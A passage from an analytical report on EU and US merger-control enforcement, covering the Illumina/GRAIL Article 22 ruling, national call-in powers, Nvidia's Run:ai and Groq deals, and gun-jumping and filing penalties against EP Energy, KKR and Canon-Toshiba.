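On 3 September 2024 the Court of Justice overturned the General Court's judgment and annulled the Commission's decisions to accept the referrals. McDermott's *Illumina/GRAIL* (2024) notes that both courts interpreted Article 22 by its wording, its history, its place in the Regulation and the Regulation's purpose, but came to opposite conclusions.

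The wording of Article 22 gave the Commission some support, since it covers "any concentration" (the Regulation's word for a merger or acquisition) below the EU thresholds and does not state that the country making the request must be able to review the deal itself. The provision's history, however, favoured Illumina. If lawmakers wrote it for countries without merger control, it makes little sense to let France use it, because France has merger control and chose thresholds that excluded the GRAIL deal.

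The General Court had also read Article 22 as a "corrective mechanism" that let the Commission review any merger with significant effects in the EU. The Court of Justice found no such mechanism in the Regulation. It said the General Court's reading upset the balance between the Regulation's aims of effective and predictable merger control.

The Court used its strongest language about the thresholds, which it called a matter of "cardinal importance". Companies must be able to work out "easily and quickly" which authority to approach, by what deadline and in what form. A company can do this from the turnover in its audited accounts, but not if the answer depends on whether the Commission will informally ask a national authority to refer the deal.

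The Court did not deny that harmful deals might escape review, but it thought the rules should be changed to catch them. According to McNelis and colleagues, it mentioned three options. The EU could revise its thresholds through a simplified procedure that does not need every member state's agreement. Countries could lower their own thresholds. A national authority could also use the law against abuse of a dominant position to challenge a merger that nobody had to notify, as the Court had allowed in the earlier case *Towercast*, though the Commission considers this option cumbersome and uncertain.

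Under the ruling, a country with merger thresholds cannot refer a deal that falls below them, but Luxembourg, which has no merger control regime, can still refer a deal of any size. Debevoise's *Post-Illumina/Grail* (2025) reports that the General Court confirmed this in 2025. The same judgment concerned the deadline for referrals. A country has 15 working days to make a request, starting when its authority has enough information for a preliminary assessment of the deal's effect on competition. A press release or an informal conversation is not enough. Debevoise therefore advises companies that want certainty to approach any authority that might be worried about their deal, so some of the unpredictability that the Court objected to remains.

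### What the Commission had to withdraw

The Court annulled only the April 2021 decisions to accept the six referrals. But all the Commission's later decisions in the case depended on them, and it withdrew those on 6 September 2024. EU Reporter's *Commission withdraws several decisions in the Illumina/GRAIL case* reprints the Commission's list of the withdrawn decisions.

| Date | Decision that the Commission withdrew |
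|---|---|
| 22 July 2021 | Opening the in-depth investigation |
| 29 October 2021 | Ordering the companies to stay separate |
| 6 September 2022 | Prohibiting the deal |
| 28 October 2022 | Renewing and adjusting the order to stay separate |
| 12 July 2023 | Fining Illumina and GRAIL |
| 12 October 2023 | Ordering Illumina to undo the deal |

The standstill applies only to deals that the Commission may review, so Illumina had breached no valid duty by closing early. It therefore no longer mattered that nobody had shown Illumina waited for clearance or that the merger was harmless.

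Illumina successfully challenged the Commission's jurisdiction and paid no fine, whereas Altice's appeals had only reduced its fines. A gun-jumping fine stands only if the authority had the power to review the deal, and an authority that stretches its power to reach one important case risks having every later decision in that case undone. The drafters of a threshold law can reduce this risk by writing any exception into the law, as the EU AI Act does by letting the Commission designate models below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk.

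Still, other companies would be unwise to copy Illumina. The General Court had ruled against it in 2022, and for two years it faced a fine, a prohibition and finally an order to sell GRAIL. The law firm Van Bael & Bellis (2024) notes that the judgment may have come too late for the deal, which Illumina had already undone in June 2024.

Crofts (2026) reports in *Grail seeks EU damages, costs over illegal veto on Illumina deal* that GRAIL sued the Commission in the EU courts on 1 April 2026. MLex's *Grail seeks €33m in compensation from EU over Illumina deal* puts the claim at €33 million plus interest. To win, GRAIL has to show that the breach of EU law was sufficiently serious and that it caused the loss. The Commission can answer that the General Court had accepted its reading of Article 22, so the mistake was not obvious. If GRAIL wins, an authority that takes a case outside its jurisdiction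 will risk paying compensation as well as losing its fine.

### National call-in powers

The judgment left the Commission one way to review small deals without new EU legislation. The Court had ruled that national authorities could not refer deals they had no power to examine under their own law. If a country gave its authority the power to call in and examine deals below the national threshold, the Commission could argue that the authority could also refer them.

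Denmark, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovenia and Sweden already had call-in powers on the day of the judgment. Weil's *Catch me if you can* quotes Teresa Ribera, who succeeded Vestager, on the "importance of member state referrals" for checking deals that might cause problems. By June 2026 nine EU countries had the powers and another twelve were due to get them in the coming years, which would bring the total to 21 of the 27 member states. The count comes from a speech by Geoffrey Gray, one of the three members of Ireland's competition authority, reported in *Nvidia defeat would be 'huge headache' for merger call-ins, Irish official says* (Boyce, 2026).

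Authorities seldom use these powers. Gray said that, apart from Italy, nearly all of the nine countries had called in only one merger each. He gave no figure for Italy. The numbers may be low partly because some of the powers are new, and they could rise as more countries adopt such powers.

Gray also called the call-in powers "pro-business" because Ireland and other countries introduced them while raising their ordinary thresholds. Ireland received about 100 merger filings in 2025, many of them for deals with very little effect on competition. He expected the higher thresholds due to take effect on 1 July 2026 to remove about half. The powers make it harder to know whether a deal will be reviewed, but if call-ins remain rare, most companies would probably accept that in return for some fifty fewer routine reviews a year. The uncertainty mainly affects large buyers of young companies, since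 those are the deals an authority is likely to call in.

### Nvidia and Run:ai

One of those buyers was Nvidia, the main supplier of the processors used in AI data centres. In 2024 it agreed to pay $700 million for Run:ai, an Israeli start-up whose software helps customers divide work among such processors. Run:ai had negligible revenue, so the deal fell below both the EU and the Italian thresholds. But Italian law allows the national authority to call in a smaller deal if it finds concrete risks for competition and certain other conditions are met. Italy used this power, and after Nvidia notified the deal there, Italy asked the Commission to take over. The US Justice Department was also examining the deal, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority refers to the Commission the Nvidia/Run:ai acquisition*.

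The Commission accepted the case on 31 October 2024, eight weeks after the Court's judgment on GRAIL. It later found no competition concerns and cleared the deal without conditions, according to a statement reprinted by EU Reporter. Nvidia sued on 10 January 2025 even though it had acquired the company. It told the judges that the Commission's position affected all of Nvidia's present and future transactions.

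In *Case T-15/25* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025), Nvidia mainly argues that the Commission has again accepted for review a deal that falls below every threshold, this time on the basis of Italian powers that are "loosely defined" and discretionary and that the authority can use after the fact. Nvidia considers this a breach of the GRAIL judgment and of the principle of legal certainty. It also argues that Italy made its request too late.

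At the hearing in March 2026, Nvidia called the referral another "unlawful attempt" to expand the Commission's powers without legislation (Boyce, 2026, *Nvidia-Run:ai referral an 'unlawful attempt' to expand EU's merger powers, judges told*). The judges asked why Nvidia had not challenged the call-in before the Italian courts (Boyce, 2026, *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn't appeal Italian call-in*). The question was awkward for Nvidia because, if the fault lies in a vague Italian law, an Italian court would seem the natural place to challenge it.

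The Commission has the better case on the narrow wording of the GRAIL judgment, because the Court objected to referrals from authorities that had no power to examine the deal, and Italy had that power. But the Court's reasoning supports Nvidia. A buyer cannot tell from its audited accounts whether a deal poses "concrete risks for competition", just as it could not have predicted the French referral of GRAIL. Nvidia's argument about timing looks weaker, since the General Court decided in 2025 that the referral deadline starts to run only when the national authority has enough information to assess the deal.

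*Nvidia gets backing from Chamber of Progress in EU court battle* (Boyce and Crofts, 2025) reports that nine countries joined the case in support of the Commission, while Chamber of Progress, an American technology lobby, supported Nvidia. Only two of the nine, Italy and Latvia, were among the eight countries with call-in powers in 2024. The other seven presumably want the Commission to be able to take such cases even when they cannot start one themselves. Much of the published commentary comes from law firms that advise buyers, and two of the lawyers listed on Cleary Gottlieb's memo about the GRAIL judgment also represent Nvidia.

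The General Court had not ruled by mid-June 2026, and there were no reports of a judgment by early December. If Nvidia won, countries could still call in deals for review under their own laws, but they could not refer those deals to Brussels. Gray called this a "huge headache", since several authorities might review the same deal at different times. Companies might like that even less than a referral, because they would have to wait for the slowest authority and could get a different answer from each.

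## EP Energy and KKR: daily penalties in the United States

In the EU, the maximum fine for gun-jumping is 10% of a company's turnover, however long the breach lasts. American law instead sets a maximum penalty for each day of violation, regardless of the company's size. For a short violation, the total is small compared with the price of a large deal. In January 2025, three oil companies agreed to pay $5.68 million, a record for gun-jumping in the United States, over a deal worth more than $1.4 billion. The total can grow much larger when violations span many deals and several years. In August 2026, the private equity firm KKR agreed to pay $250 million to settle claims about its merger filings.

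### How the daily penalty works

Congress set the maximum penalty at $10,000 a day in 1976, and the government now adjusts it for inflation. It was $51,744 in early January 2025 and then rose to $53,088. The next annual increase was due in January 2026, but Hinckley Allen's *Revised Hart-Scott-Rodino Thresholds for 2026* reported that the government had not yet announced one. Cooley's *DOJ Announces 'Historic' $250 Million Penalty for HSR Filing Violations* still gave the maximum as $53,088 in September 2026.

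At that rate, a year-long violation costs at most $19.4 million. Altice breached the European standstill for four months and eleven days and paid €62.25 million for that offence alone. The American maximum for the same period would be about $7 million.

For a small company, the daily penalty can exceed a fine capped at 10% of turnover. Suppose a company with $50 million in annual sales closes a reportable deal without filing and notices five years later. In theory it could owe about $97 million, nearly twice its yearly sales, whereas the cap would limit the fine to $5 million. Relative to sales, the daily penalty is therefore heaviest for small companies and long violations, and lightest for a huge company that jumps the gun by a few weeks. The same penalty would apply to Nvidia if the agencies decided that it should have reported its deal with the chip start-up Groq. Some American AI bills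 also set penalties by the day.

The European Commission imposes its own fines, and companies can then challenge them in court. In the United States, the government has to sue, and a judge sets the penalty. Most companies settle first, so American courts have had few occasions to explain how large a penalty should be. When they do settle, the Justice Department typically files its complaint and the proposed settlement on the same day, the public has 60 days to comment, and the judge decides whether the settlement is in the public interest. Customers and competitors cannot sue over HSR Act violations.

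### XCL, Verdun and EP Energy

On 26 July 2021, XCL Resources and Verdun Oil, two oil producers run by the same managers, agreed to buy a third, EP Energy, for $1.445 billion. XCL produced oil in the Uinta Basin in Utah, Verdun in the Eagle Ford area of Texas, and EP in both. According to the government's explanation of the settlement in the Federal Register (2025), XCL and EP were two of only four significant producers in the Uinta Basin.

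The companies reported the deal to both agencies, but the government accused them of carrying it out during the waiting period. The details come from the Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties and Equitable Relief* (2025). The companies settled, so no court tested the allegations, but many rest on the companies' own emails and contract.

The purchase agreement required EP to get approval from XCL or Verdun for any operation likely to cost more than $250,000, with no exception for ordinary business. This threshold was less than 0.02% of the purchase price, and low for a business that hires drilling rigs. EP also needed approval to continue developing its wells and to hire field staff. It asked permission even for purchases below the threshold, such as gauges.

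The buyers had refused to sign without these rights. During the negotiations, XCL's executives wrote that the buyers' deposit would more than cover the damage from 60 days of delayed production, and that "we are unable to move off this point". A deposit could compensate the seller if the deal fell through, but it would not help the refineries that needed EP's oil.

On the afternoon the companies signed, an EP executive congratulated XCL and asked it to confirm an instruction: "Shut down all currently planned fracs until after the close." (Fracs are hydraulic fracturing jobs, which pump fluid into a well to make the oil flow.) The executive warned that EP had already sold more oil than it could now deliver. XCL confirmed the shutdown, and the agreement made the buyers liable for the consequences.

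The shutdown lasted about three weeks. XCL let EP resume around 17 August, after the companies realised the FTC would investigate the deal in full, but EP still had to submit its plans for approval.

In September and October, EP ran short of oil. XCL covered the shortfall with its own oil or oil it bought on the market, and it dealt directly with EP's customers. One customer forwarded EP's forecast to XCL and asked whether EP would really have the oil.

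In Texas, Verdun began to influence EP's prices two days after signing. A Verdun sales employee had seen EP's contracts in the online archive EP had set up so the buyers could assess the business. Verdun noticed that some prices were below market and told EP to raise them in the next round of contracts, which EP did. EP also sent daily reports on its production and sales to Verdun and XCL, where sales staff could read them.

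On 27 October 2021 the companies amended the agreement so that EP could run its own business again. The FTC's review continued until March 2022, when the companies agreed to sell EP's entire Utah business to another producer, Crescent Energy. XCL had therefore directed its competitor for part of the review, in the market that concerned the FTC.

### When a buyer becomes an owner

The American test is whether the buyer has acquired "beneficial ownership" of the target, whereas the EU courts in the Altice case asked whether a step contributed to a lasting change of control. A company can have beneficial ownership without holding any shares. Signs of it include making the target's everyday decisions, taking on its contractual obligations, receiving its sensitive information and sharing in its profits or losses. XCL and Verdun clearly showed the first three signs and also bore the financial risk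 of EP's missed deliveries.

The American and European tests are worded differently, but a contract like Altice's or XCL's would probably fail both. Those contracts gave the buyers a veto over ordinary business decisions, and both buyers used it.

Many of these clauses were common in the industry. Gibson Dunn's *FTC Secures Record Gun Jumping Penalty* (2025) notes that oil and gas agreements typically require the buyer's approval for major spending and contracts. The government answered that even a common clause can violate the HSR Act. Still, it did not object to the usual promises to run the business normally and protect its value. A prudent buyer could have obtained those promises and left the drilling decisions to EP.

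The government's claim about harm to the public is less convincing. The FTC said EP's shortage came when Americans were paying "skyrocketing prices at the pump". The shutdown probably hurt EP's customers in Utah, but oil prices were rising worldwide as countries lifted their COVID-19 restrictions. A three-week halt at one producer is unlikely to have noticeably affected petrol prices across the country, and the government did not estimate any such effect.

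### The price of 94 days

The government counted 94 days of violation, from the signing to the amendment. At the daily rate in force when the companies settled, the maximum penalty for each company was 94 × $51,744, or about $4.86 million, which comes to $14.6 million for all three.

XCL and Verdun together agreed to pay $2,842,188.50, and EP agreed to pay the same amount. The total of $5,684,377 was about 39% of the $14.6 million maximum for the three companies and 0.4% of the price of the deal. The maximum would have been 1% of the price. The government said it accepted less than the maximum partly because the companies were willing to settle, which saved it a long investigation and a trial.

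EP paid the seller's half of the penalty, but Verdun, one of the buyers, had owned EP since March 2022. Unless the purchase agreement provided otherwise, EP's former owners, who had accepted the veto rights, paid nothing.

The settlement also restricts the companies for ten years. They may not give a buyer control over a target's ordinary decisions before the waiting period ends, and they may not exchange pricing and customer details without safeguards. They must appoint a compliance officer, train staff every year and open their records to government inspectors. For companies that often buy and sell oil fields, these terms may be a greater burden than the penalty.

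A few months earlier, Legends Hospitality had paid $3.5 million in another gun-jumping case. A company planning a billion-dollar purchase could easily treat such sums as a minor expense. The risk of a longer investigation or a court order blocking the deal is probably a stronger reason to wait.

### Missed filings and second chances

The agencies are much more lenient with companies that miss a filing by accident. They expect the company to submit a corrective filing as soon as it notices the mistake, explain how it happened and describe how it will avoid another. They usually seek no penalty for a first mistake. This makes sense because the agencies may never find out about an unreported deal, and a company that expected a large penalty would have little reason to come forward.

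The leniency does not usually extend to a second mistake. In 2013 Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, made a corrective filing for one purchase of shares and paid nothing. Later that year it missed another filing when it converted notes issued by the building materials company USG into shares. It corrected the mistake within weeks, but the FTC sought a penalty, and Berkshire paid $896,000 in 2014. This was the maximum penalty at the time, $16,000 a day, for 56 days. Those days included the waiting period after the corrective filing, because a company remains in violation until that period ends.

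Richard Fairbank, the chief executive of the bank Capital One, paid $637,950 in 2021 for failing to report shares in the bank that he had received as part of his pay. He too had missed filings before. Nobody suggested that his receiving the shares threatened competition, but the HSR Act penalises the failure to report whether or not the deal does any harm.

Penalties are higher when the government believes that a company avoided filing on purpose. In July 2026, the medical device maker Edwards Lifesciences and Genesis MedTech, which had sold it a business, agreed to pay $12 million after the government alleged that they had structured the deal to stay below the threshold. Edwards's share was $10 million, according to the FTC. Weil's *Mind the Threshold* gives the previous record for failing to file as $11 million, set in 2016.

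### KKR's altered documents

KKR buys and sells companies for a living, and it has made more than 100 merger filings since 2021. On 14 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Justice Department sued it over 16 deals from 2021 and 2022. The department accused KKR of leaving required documents out of its filings for ten deals, altering documents in its filings for eight and not filing at all for two. (The numbers add up to more than 16 because four filings had both missing and altered documents.)

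Most of the missing documents were written for senior managers about competition, market shares or the benefits of a deal. Companies must include these in their filings, and an executive certifies under penalty of perjury that the filing is complete. The agencies value them because managers deciding whether to spend hundreds of millions of dollars need an honest account of the competition.

The Department of Justice's *United States of America v. KKR & Co. Inc* (2025) gives the most detail on Emsi, a company that analyses job market data. KKR bought it in 2021 for about $350 million and merged it with Burning Glass, a leading competitor that KKR already owned. KKR submitted two of the required documents and left out 28. Some of the omitted documents described a "two-player market" and discussed possible price rises after the merger. A KKR partner had circled the "Competitive Behavior" section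 of a chart and written "need to revise for HSR purposes". A colleague deleted the whole section before KKR filed.

After the merger, KKR hired a consultant to study prices. The consultant recommended an average increase of about 20%, partly because there was less competition, and the merged company adopted a strategy of raising its prices. KKR submitted the missing documents almost two years after the deal closed, but that filing still included the altered chart.

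In another filing, KKR removed 40 of the 48 pages of one document. An employee collecting papers for a third deal wrote to a senior executive at the firm, "I've always been told less is more", and the executive agreed.

KKR had made corrective filings for the two unreported deals more than seven months after they closed. It told the FTC that the failures to report were inadvertent and exceptional. The Justice Department later included both failures in its lawsuit and argued that they were part of a pattern. A corrective filing therefore doesn't guarantee that a company will avoid a lawsuit, particularly if investigators find other problems later.

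The department seems to have noticed some of the missing documents only because KKR had submitted so few. When KKR tried to buy another job data company, TalentNeuron, in 2022, it submitted just two documents. After the department asked about this, KKR found more and eventually abandoned the deal. If KKR had submitted many documents and left out only the most damaging one, officials might not have noticed.

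### From $650 million to $250 million

The government sought more than $650 million, which it calculated to be the statutory maximum. At $51,744 a day, that is over 12,500 days of violation, or an average of more than two years for each of the 16 deals. The total was so high because an incomplete filing does not start the waiting period. On the government's theory, KKR was therefore in violation every day from closing a deal until it corrected the filing.

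KKR asked the court to dismiss the case. It called the penalties "draconian, unconstitutional and unprecedented" and the errors "immaterial", according to Law360's *United States Of America v. KKR & Co. Inc. et al*. KKR also sued the government, asking a court to declare that it had not broken the law, and challenged the constitutionality of the FTC's rules on which documents to submit.

KKR had reason to call the penalty excessive, because the daily maximum is the same for a deleted page as for a hidden merger, and the total depends heavily on how long an error goes unnoticed. But if the government's account is right, it is hard to accept KKR's description of the errors as immaterial in Emsi's case, because the deleted section was about competition, which the agencies needed to assess.

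The two sides settled on 26 August 2026 for $250 million. Like the three oil companies, KKR agreed to pay a little under 40% of the maximum penalty the government calculated. The agreement covers KKR's filings up to the date of the lawsuit, not just those for the 16 deals. Nixon Peabody's *Private equity firm KKR to pay $250M for alleged HSR Act violations* (2026) reports that the court approved the initial agreement two days after the settlement. The Department of Justice's *Stipulation and Order* (2026) gives the public 60 days to comment before the court can enter the final judgment, and KKR's payment depends on that judgment.

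KKR and the government reached a tentative deal for around $250 million shortly before the 2024 election but never completed it, according to a Bloomberg report republished by Claims Journal (2026). If so, the amount hardly changed over almost two more years of dispute.

KKR admitted no wrongdoing. It maintains that it acted in good faith and that its filing process was "consistent with industry practice". That defence is worrying because it implies that other firms' filings may have similar gaps. In its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), KKR told investors that the penalty would have no financial impact because outside law firms would reimburse the full amount. The lawyers who prepare merger filings will presumably be more careful, but KKR will pay nothing even though the government had accused its own staff of altering the documents.

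The settlement also ended a criminal investigation. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Record DOJ Penalty for Alleged “Systemic” HSR Violation*, based on a law firm's memo, notes that neither agency had claimed that any of KKR's purchases broke the antitrust laws. However, the Justice Department had opened an investigation into the Emsi merger after it was completed, and KKR reported that the department closed all its related investigations when it settled. The settlement does not require KKR to undo the merger or its price rises. The HSR Act was meant to spare the government from having to undo completed mergers, but a defective filing put the government back in that position here.

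Altice, Illumina, the oil companies and KKR all faced penalties that were small compared with the deals.

| Case | Penalty | Share of the deal's price |
|---|---|---|
| Altice (final amount, 2023) | €115.2 million | 1.6% |
| Illumina (2023, later withdrawn) | €432 million | About 6% |
| XCL, Verdun and EP Energy (2025) | $5.7 million | 0.4% |
| KKR (2026, for 16 deals together) | $250 million | About 1% |

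The percentage for KKR is based on Bloomberg's estimate that the 16 deals were worth more than $24.7 billion in total. KKR's penalty was more than 20 times the previous American record, but averaged less than $16 million a deal.

### European fines for misleading information

The European Commission has imposed much larger fines for wrong information about a single deal. In 2017 it fined Facebook €110 million over the purchase of WhatsApp. Facebook had told the Commission in 2014 that it could not reliably match the two services' user accounts automatically. Two years later, WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers to their Facebook profiles. The Commission found that Facebook's staff had known in 2014 that such matching was possible.

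The European Commission fined General Electric €52 million in 2019. While seeking approval to buy a maker of wind turbine blades, General Electric had told the Commission that it was not developing an offshore turbine more powerful than its existing one, but it was already offering customers one twice as powerful. The Commission learned of this from another company, and General Electric had to withdraw its notification and file again.

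The Commission fined Facebook and General Electric for misleading it, not for harming competition. It left Facebook's clearance in place because the wrong information had not affected the outcome, and it approved General Electric's purchase after the second filing.

The American maximum rises each day a mistake lasts, while the European cap of 1% of turnover is the same whether the Commission discovers a false statement after a month or after three years. The daily increase gives a company a strong reason to correct a mistake once it notices one, but it also makes the penalty depend partly on how quickly officials find out. The European approach seems fairer for a false statement, which does its damage while the authority is deciding.

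### The limit on what a form may demand

The FTC also expanded its filing form to get better information. The new form took effect on 10 February 2025 and required, among other things, written descriptions of where the companies compete and how they supply each other. The FTC estimated that the average filing would take 105 hours to prepare, up from 37. With about 2,555 deals reported in fiscal 2026 and two companies filing for each, the increase would add roughly 350,000 hours of work a year.

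The US Chamber of Commerce and three other business groups had sued a month before the form took effect. Andrew Ferguson, who became FTC chairman under President Trump, continued to defend the form, so it had support from FTC leaders of both parties. Davis Polk's *District Court Vacates FTC's New HSR Rules* quotes him as calling it "long overdue".

Judge Jeremy Kernodle struck down the whole form on 12 February 2026 because the FTC had not shown benefits that would justify its "significant and widespread costs", as quoted in Lewis Rice's *Fifth Circuit Order Reverts HSR Filings to Old Form*.

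Expecting the FTC to name an illegal merger that only the new form would have caught is asking a lot, because an agency rarely learns about the harmful mergers it has missed. The Emsi deal is not such an example, even though the Justice Department believed it had raised prices, because the old form already required the documents that KKR left out. If the department's account is right, the problem was a false filing, which a longer form would not have prevented.

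The appeals court suspended the ruling for a few weeks while it considered the FTC's request to keep the new form during its appeal, then refused that request in March. The old form returned immediately, though companies could still use the new one (Bromley, English and Todaro, 2026, *FTC Reverts to Old HSR Form After Fifth Circuit Denial*). Few are likely to do so, because the new form takes an extra 68 hours of work.

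## Canon–Toshiba and Nvidia–Groq: whether a deal's structure can avoid a filing

Some companies structure a deal so that they can file later or not at all. In March 2016 the camera maker Canon paid the full price for a Toshiba subsidiary months before the authorities cleared the purchase, and argued that it had not yet taken control of the business. Authorities in Europe and the United States rejected that argument. In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to pay up to $20 billion to license the technology of Groq, a chip start-up, and hired its founder without buying the company. This deal is harder to fit into the merger rules because Nvidia may never own Groq, while Canon was always going to own the subsidiary.

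### How Canon paid before it took control

Toshiba had overstated its profits by billions of dollars, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Canon Inc. and Toshiba Corporation* (2019). The company feared it would have to report negative equity, or owing more than it owned, when its financial year ended on 31 March 2016. It therefore put up for sale Toshiba Medical Systems, which makes scanners and other medical equipment. Final bids were due on 4 March, which left too little time even for the 30-day American waiting period.

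According to the European Commission's decision fining Canon, *Case M.8179* (2019), Toshiba first suggested that the buyer take just under 20% of the shares and pay for the rest in advance. Toshiba would keep control until the authorities cleared the deal, and would refund most of the advance payment if they had not done so by the end of June. Canon instead offered a payment that Toshiba could keep whatever the authorities decided. Toshiba noted that this structure was complex and risky under competition law, but it chose Canon because no other bidder would pay in full before clearance.

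| Date in 2016 | Step |
|---|---|
| 8 March | A law firm sets up MS Holding, a company with about $300 in capital. Its three shareholders are a lawyer, an accountant and a business executive. |
| 15–16 March | Toshiba Medical replaces its ordinary shares with 20 voting shares, one non-voting share and 100 options on about 135 million further voting shares. |
| 17 March | MS Holding buys the 20 voting shares for about €800. Canon buys the non-voting share for about €40 and the options for about €5.28 billion. |
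| 12 August | Canon notifies the European Commission. |
| 19 September | The Commission clears the deal. |
| 19 December | With the last clearance in hand, from China, Canon exercises its options. |

Two days later Toshiba Medical bought out MS Holding for about €300,000, a price the companies had fixed in advance. For nine months, three people who had paid €800 had held all the votes in a company worth more than €5 billion. Canon could not get its money back during that time, and if an authority had blocked the purchase, it could only have sold its options to another buyer.

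Canon contacted the Commission on 11 March, before signing, and announced the purchase on the day it signed, so it was not hiding the deal. The next day, an anonymous complainant wrote to the Commission suggesting that Canon had broken the rules. The Commission found no threat to competition and cleared the deal, but by then it was already investigating Canon for gun-jumping.

### Why the Commission treated the two steps as one deal

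Canon argued that it had gained control only in December, after every authority had approved the deal. The Commission accepted that Canon had not controlled Toshiba Medical before then. Nobody accused Canon of setting prices or approving contracts, as Altice had done at PT Portugal.

But the Commission treated the March and December steps as a single merger. Applying a test from an earlier case, *Cementbouw*, it considered whether the companies would have agreed to each transaction on its own. Toshiba would not have sold all the votes in a €5.28 billion company for €800 unless someone else was paying the rest, and Canon would not have paid the company's full value for options it did not expect to use. The sale to MS Holding was also conditional on the sale to Canon, and Canon's lawyers had commented on MS Holding's founding documents.

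The Commission then had to show that the March step had contributed to a lasting change of control, which is the *Ernst & Young* test that the courts also applied to Altice. The step had ended Toshiba's control of the company and given Canon sole power to decide who would own it next.

Canon's best argument was that the Commission's reasoning would make every purchase of an option on a controlling stake a breach of the standstill, even though investors often buy such options. The Commission replied that an ordinary option costs a small part of the share price, and its holder decides later whether to pay the rest. Canon had already paid everything except an exercise price of ¥1 per option, or about a dollar in total, so it had effectively nothing left to decide. This answer is convincing, and it means that buying an ordinary option would not breach the standstill.

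Canon also argued that the March step was unnecessary because it could have bought the shares after clearance. The General Court of the European Union's *Judgment in Case T-609/19 Canon v Commission* (2022) rejected this because, without the two steps, Toshiba could not have given up the company and irreversibly collected the money before the end of March. This reasoning is a little circular, since the March step was necessary only to a structure the companies designed themselves. But on Canon's view, any company could defend an early closing by pointing out that it could have waited.

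The court also rejected the idea that a company must have partial control before it can partially implement a merger. A company either has decisive influence over another or it does not, so "partial control" makes no sense as a test.

It is less obvious what harm Canon did, because it had not run the business and the merger itself was harmless. The main objection is that Toshiba had already sold Toshiba Medical. If the Commission had prohibited Canon's purchase, the company could not simply have returned to Toshiba, and Canon would have chosen its new owner.

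The Commission fined Canon €14 million for failing to notify in time and €14 million for breaching the standstill. The €28 million total was about 0.5% of the price. Canon's turnover was €30.3 billion, so each fine could legally have exceeded €3 billion. The Commission said it took into account that the merger raised no concerns and that the standstill breach lasted only six months and two days. As in Altice's case, it imposed equal fines for a one-day offence and one that lasted months. The General Court upheld the decision in full on 18 May 2022, eighteen months before the Court of Justice found that the Commission had not properly explained Altice's equal fines. According to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *EU General Court Confirms EC Decision Fining Canon €28 Million* (2022), authorities in the United States, China and Japan reached similar conclusions about Canon's deal.

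### The American rule against avoidance

The Commission had to argue from the meaning of "implementation", but American officials have an explicit rule, section 801.90 of the regulations under the HSR Act (16 CFR 801.90). If companies use a transaction or device "for the purpose of avoiding the obligation to comply" with the Act, officials and courts must disregard it and decide from the substance of the transaction whether the companies had to file. LegalFix's *§ 801.90* reproduces the rule with an example in which two companies want to form a joint venture and one of them creates a new subsidiary instead of filing.

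The government therefore has to show that the companies chose the structure to avoid the Act and that the Act covers the underlying transaction. For a purchase of shares, the second point depends on who has beneficial ownership. The Department of Justice lists four signs of it: the right to any gain in value, the risk of any loss, the right to vote the shares or choose who votes them, and the power to sell them.

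Canon and Toshiba more or less admitted why they structured the deal as they did, saying it "simply was not possible" to complete a significant purchase of shares before the end of Toshiba's financial year because of the merger reviews. The reason for the sale was financial, and nobody claimed they wanted to harm competition. In the Department of Justice's *Canon Inc., Toshiba Corporation Agree to Pay $5 Million*, an FTC official said that evading the filing undermines the system whether or not the motive was anticompetitive.

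MS Holding had the voting power in Toshiba Medical, but Canon had all the risk and nearly all the possible gain. The government also argued that MS Holding behaved as if it were looking after the company for Canon. An independent owner with full voting power and a fixed payment due would have taken as much money as possible out of Toshiba Medical before Canon took over, but MS Holding sold no assets and took only a small fraction of the profits as dividends.

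Canon and MS Holding filed in the United States on 26 April 2016, before Canon exercised its options. The government considered this too late, and Toshiba had not filed at all. The companies amended the filings in July, under protest, and the waiting period ended on 22 August, which brought the violation to 159 days. At $40,000 a day, the maximum penalty was $6.36 million for each company, and the government sought at least that much in its complaint.

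In June 2019 Canon and Toshiba each agreed to pay $2.5 million. Hogan Lovells' *"Devices for avoidance" don't avoid HSR penalties* (2019) notes that the agencies often penalise only the buyer, but here the seller paid as well. Each penalty was 39% of the $6.36 million maximum, and the oil companies and KKR later settled for almost the same share of their maximum. Together the two penalties were 0.08% of the $6.1 billion price. Toshiba had avoided reporting negative equity, which was surely worth far more to it than $2.5 million.

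A filing threshold for AI models would probably need a similar rule, because a developer might split its training so that no single run exceeded the limit. Officials would likewise have to prove why the developer had split the training and decide what counted as one model.

### Nvidia's licence from Groq

Groq designs chips for inference, which means running AI models after they are trained. Nvidia controls roughly 90% of the market for high-end data centre graphics processors, but it faces more competition in inference. On 24 December 2025 the companies announced that Nvidia would take a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology, so Groq can still license it to others. Groq's founder and chief executive, Jonathan Ross, its president, Sunny Madra, and other staff moved to Nvidia. In March 2026 Nvidia presented an inference processor that uses Groq's technology.

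Most sources put the price at $20 billion, but the Reuters reporter Méndez gives $17 billion. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* suggests that one figure might cover only the licence and the other also the hiring, though it says nobody has established this. The difference does not affect whether Nvidia had to file, since either price is far above the US threshold.

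Merger filings are confidential, and none for the Groq deal has become public. Nvidia's critics assume that the company did not file. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said in January 2026 that technology companies had recently made such deals without notifying the agency. As reported in Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026), he pointed out that the HSR Act applies only when a company acquires "assets or stock". He saw no single rule for when hiring a team counts as such an acquisition, but said that the FTC might issue guidance.

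Democratic senators have argued in two letters that Nvidia's deal does cross that line. On 4 February, Elizabeth Warren, Ron Wyden and Richard Blumenthal asked the antitrust agencies to block or reverse such deals if they broke antitrust law (Senator Warren's office, 2026). On 19 March, Warren and Blumenthal wrote to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that Nvidia had "effectively acquired Groq in all but name", and they quoted rule 801.90 (Senator Warren's office, 2026). They asked him why Nvidia had not simply bought the company, whether it had wanted to avoid antitrust scrutiny, and what percentage of Groq's staff it had hired or would hire.

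### Earlier licence-and-hire deals

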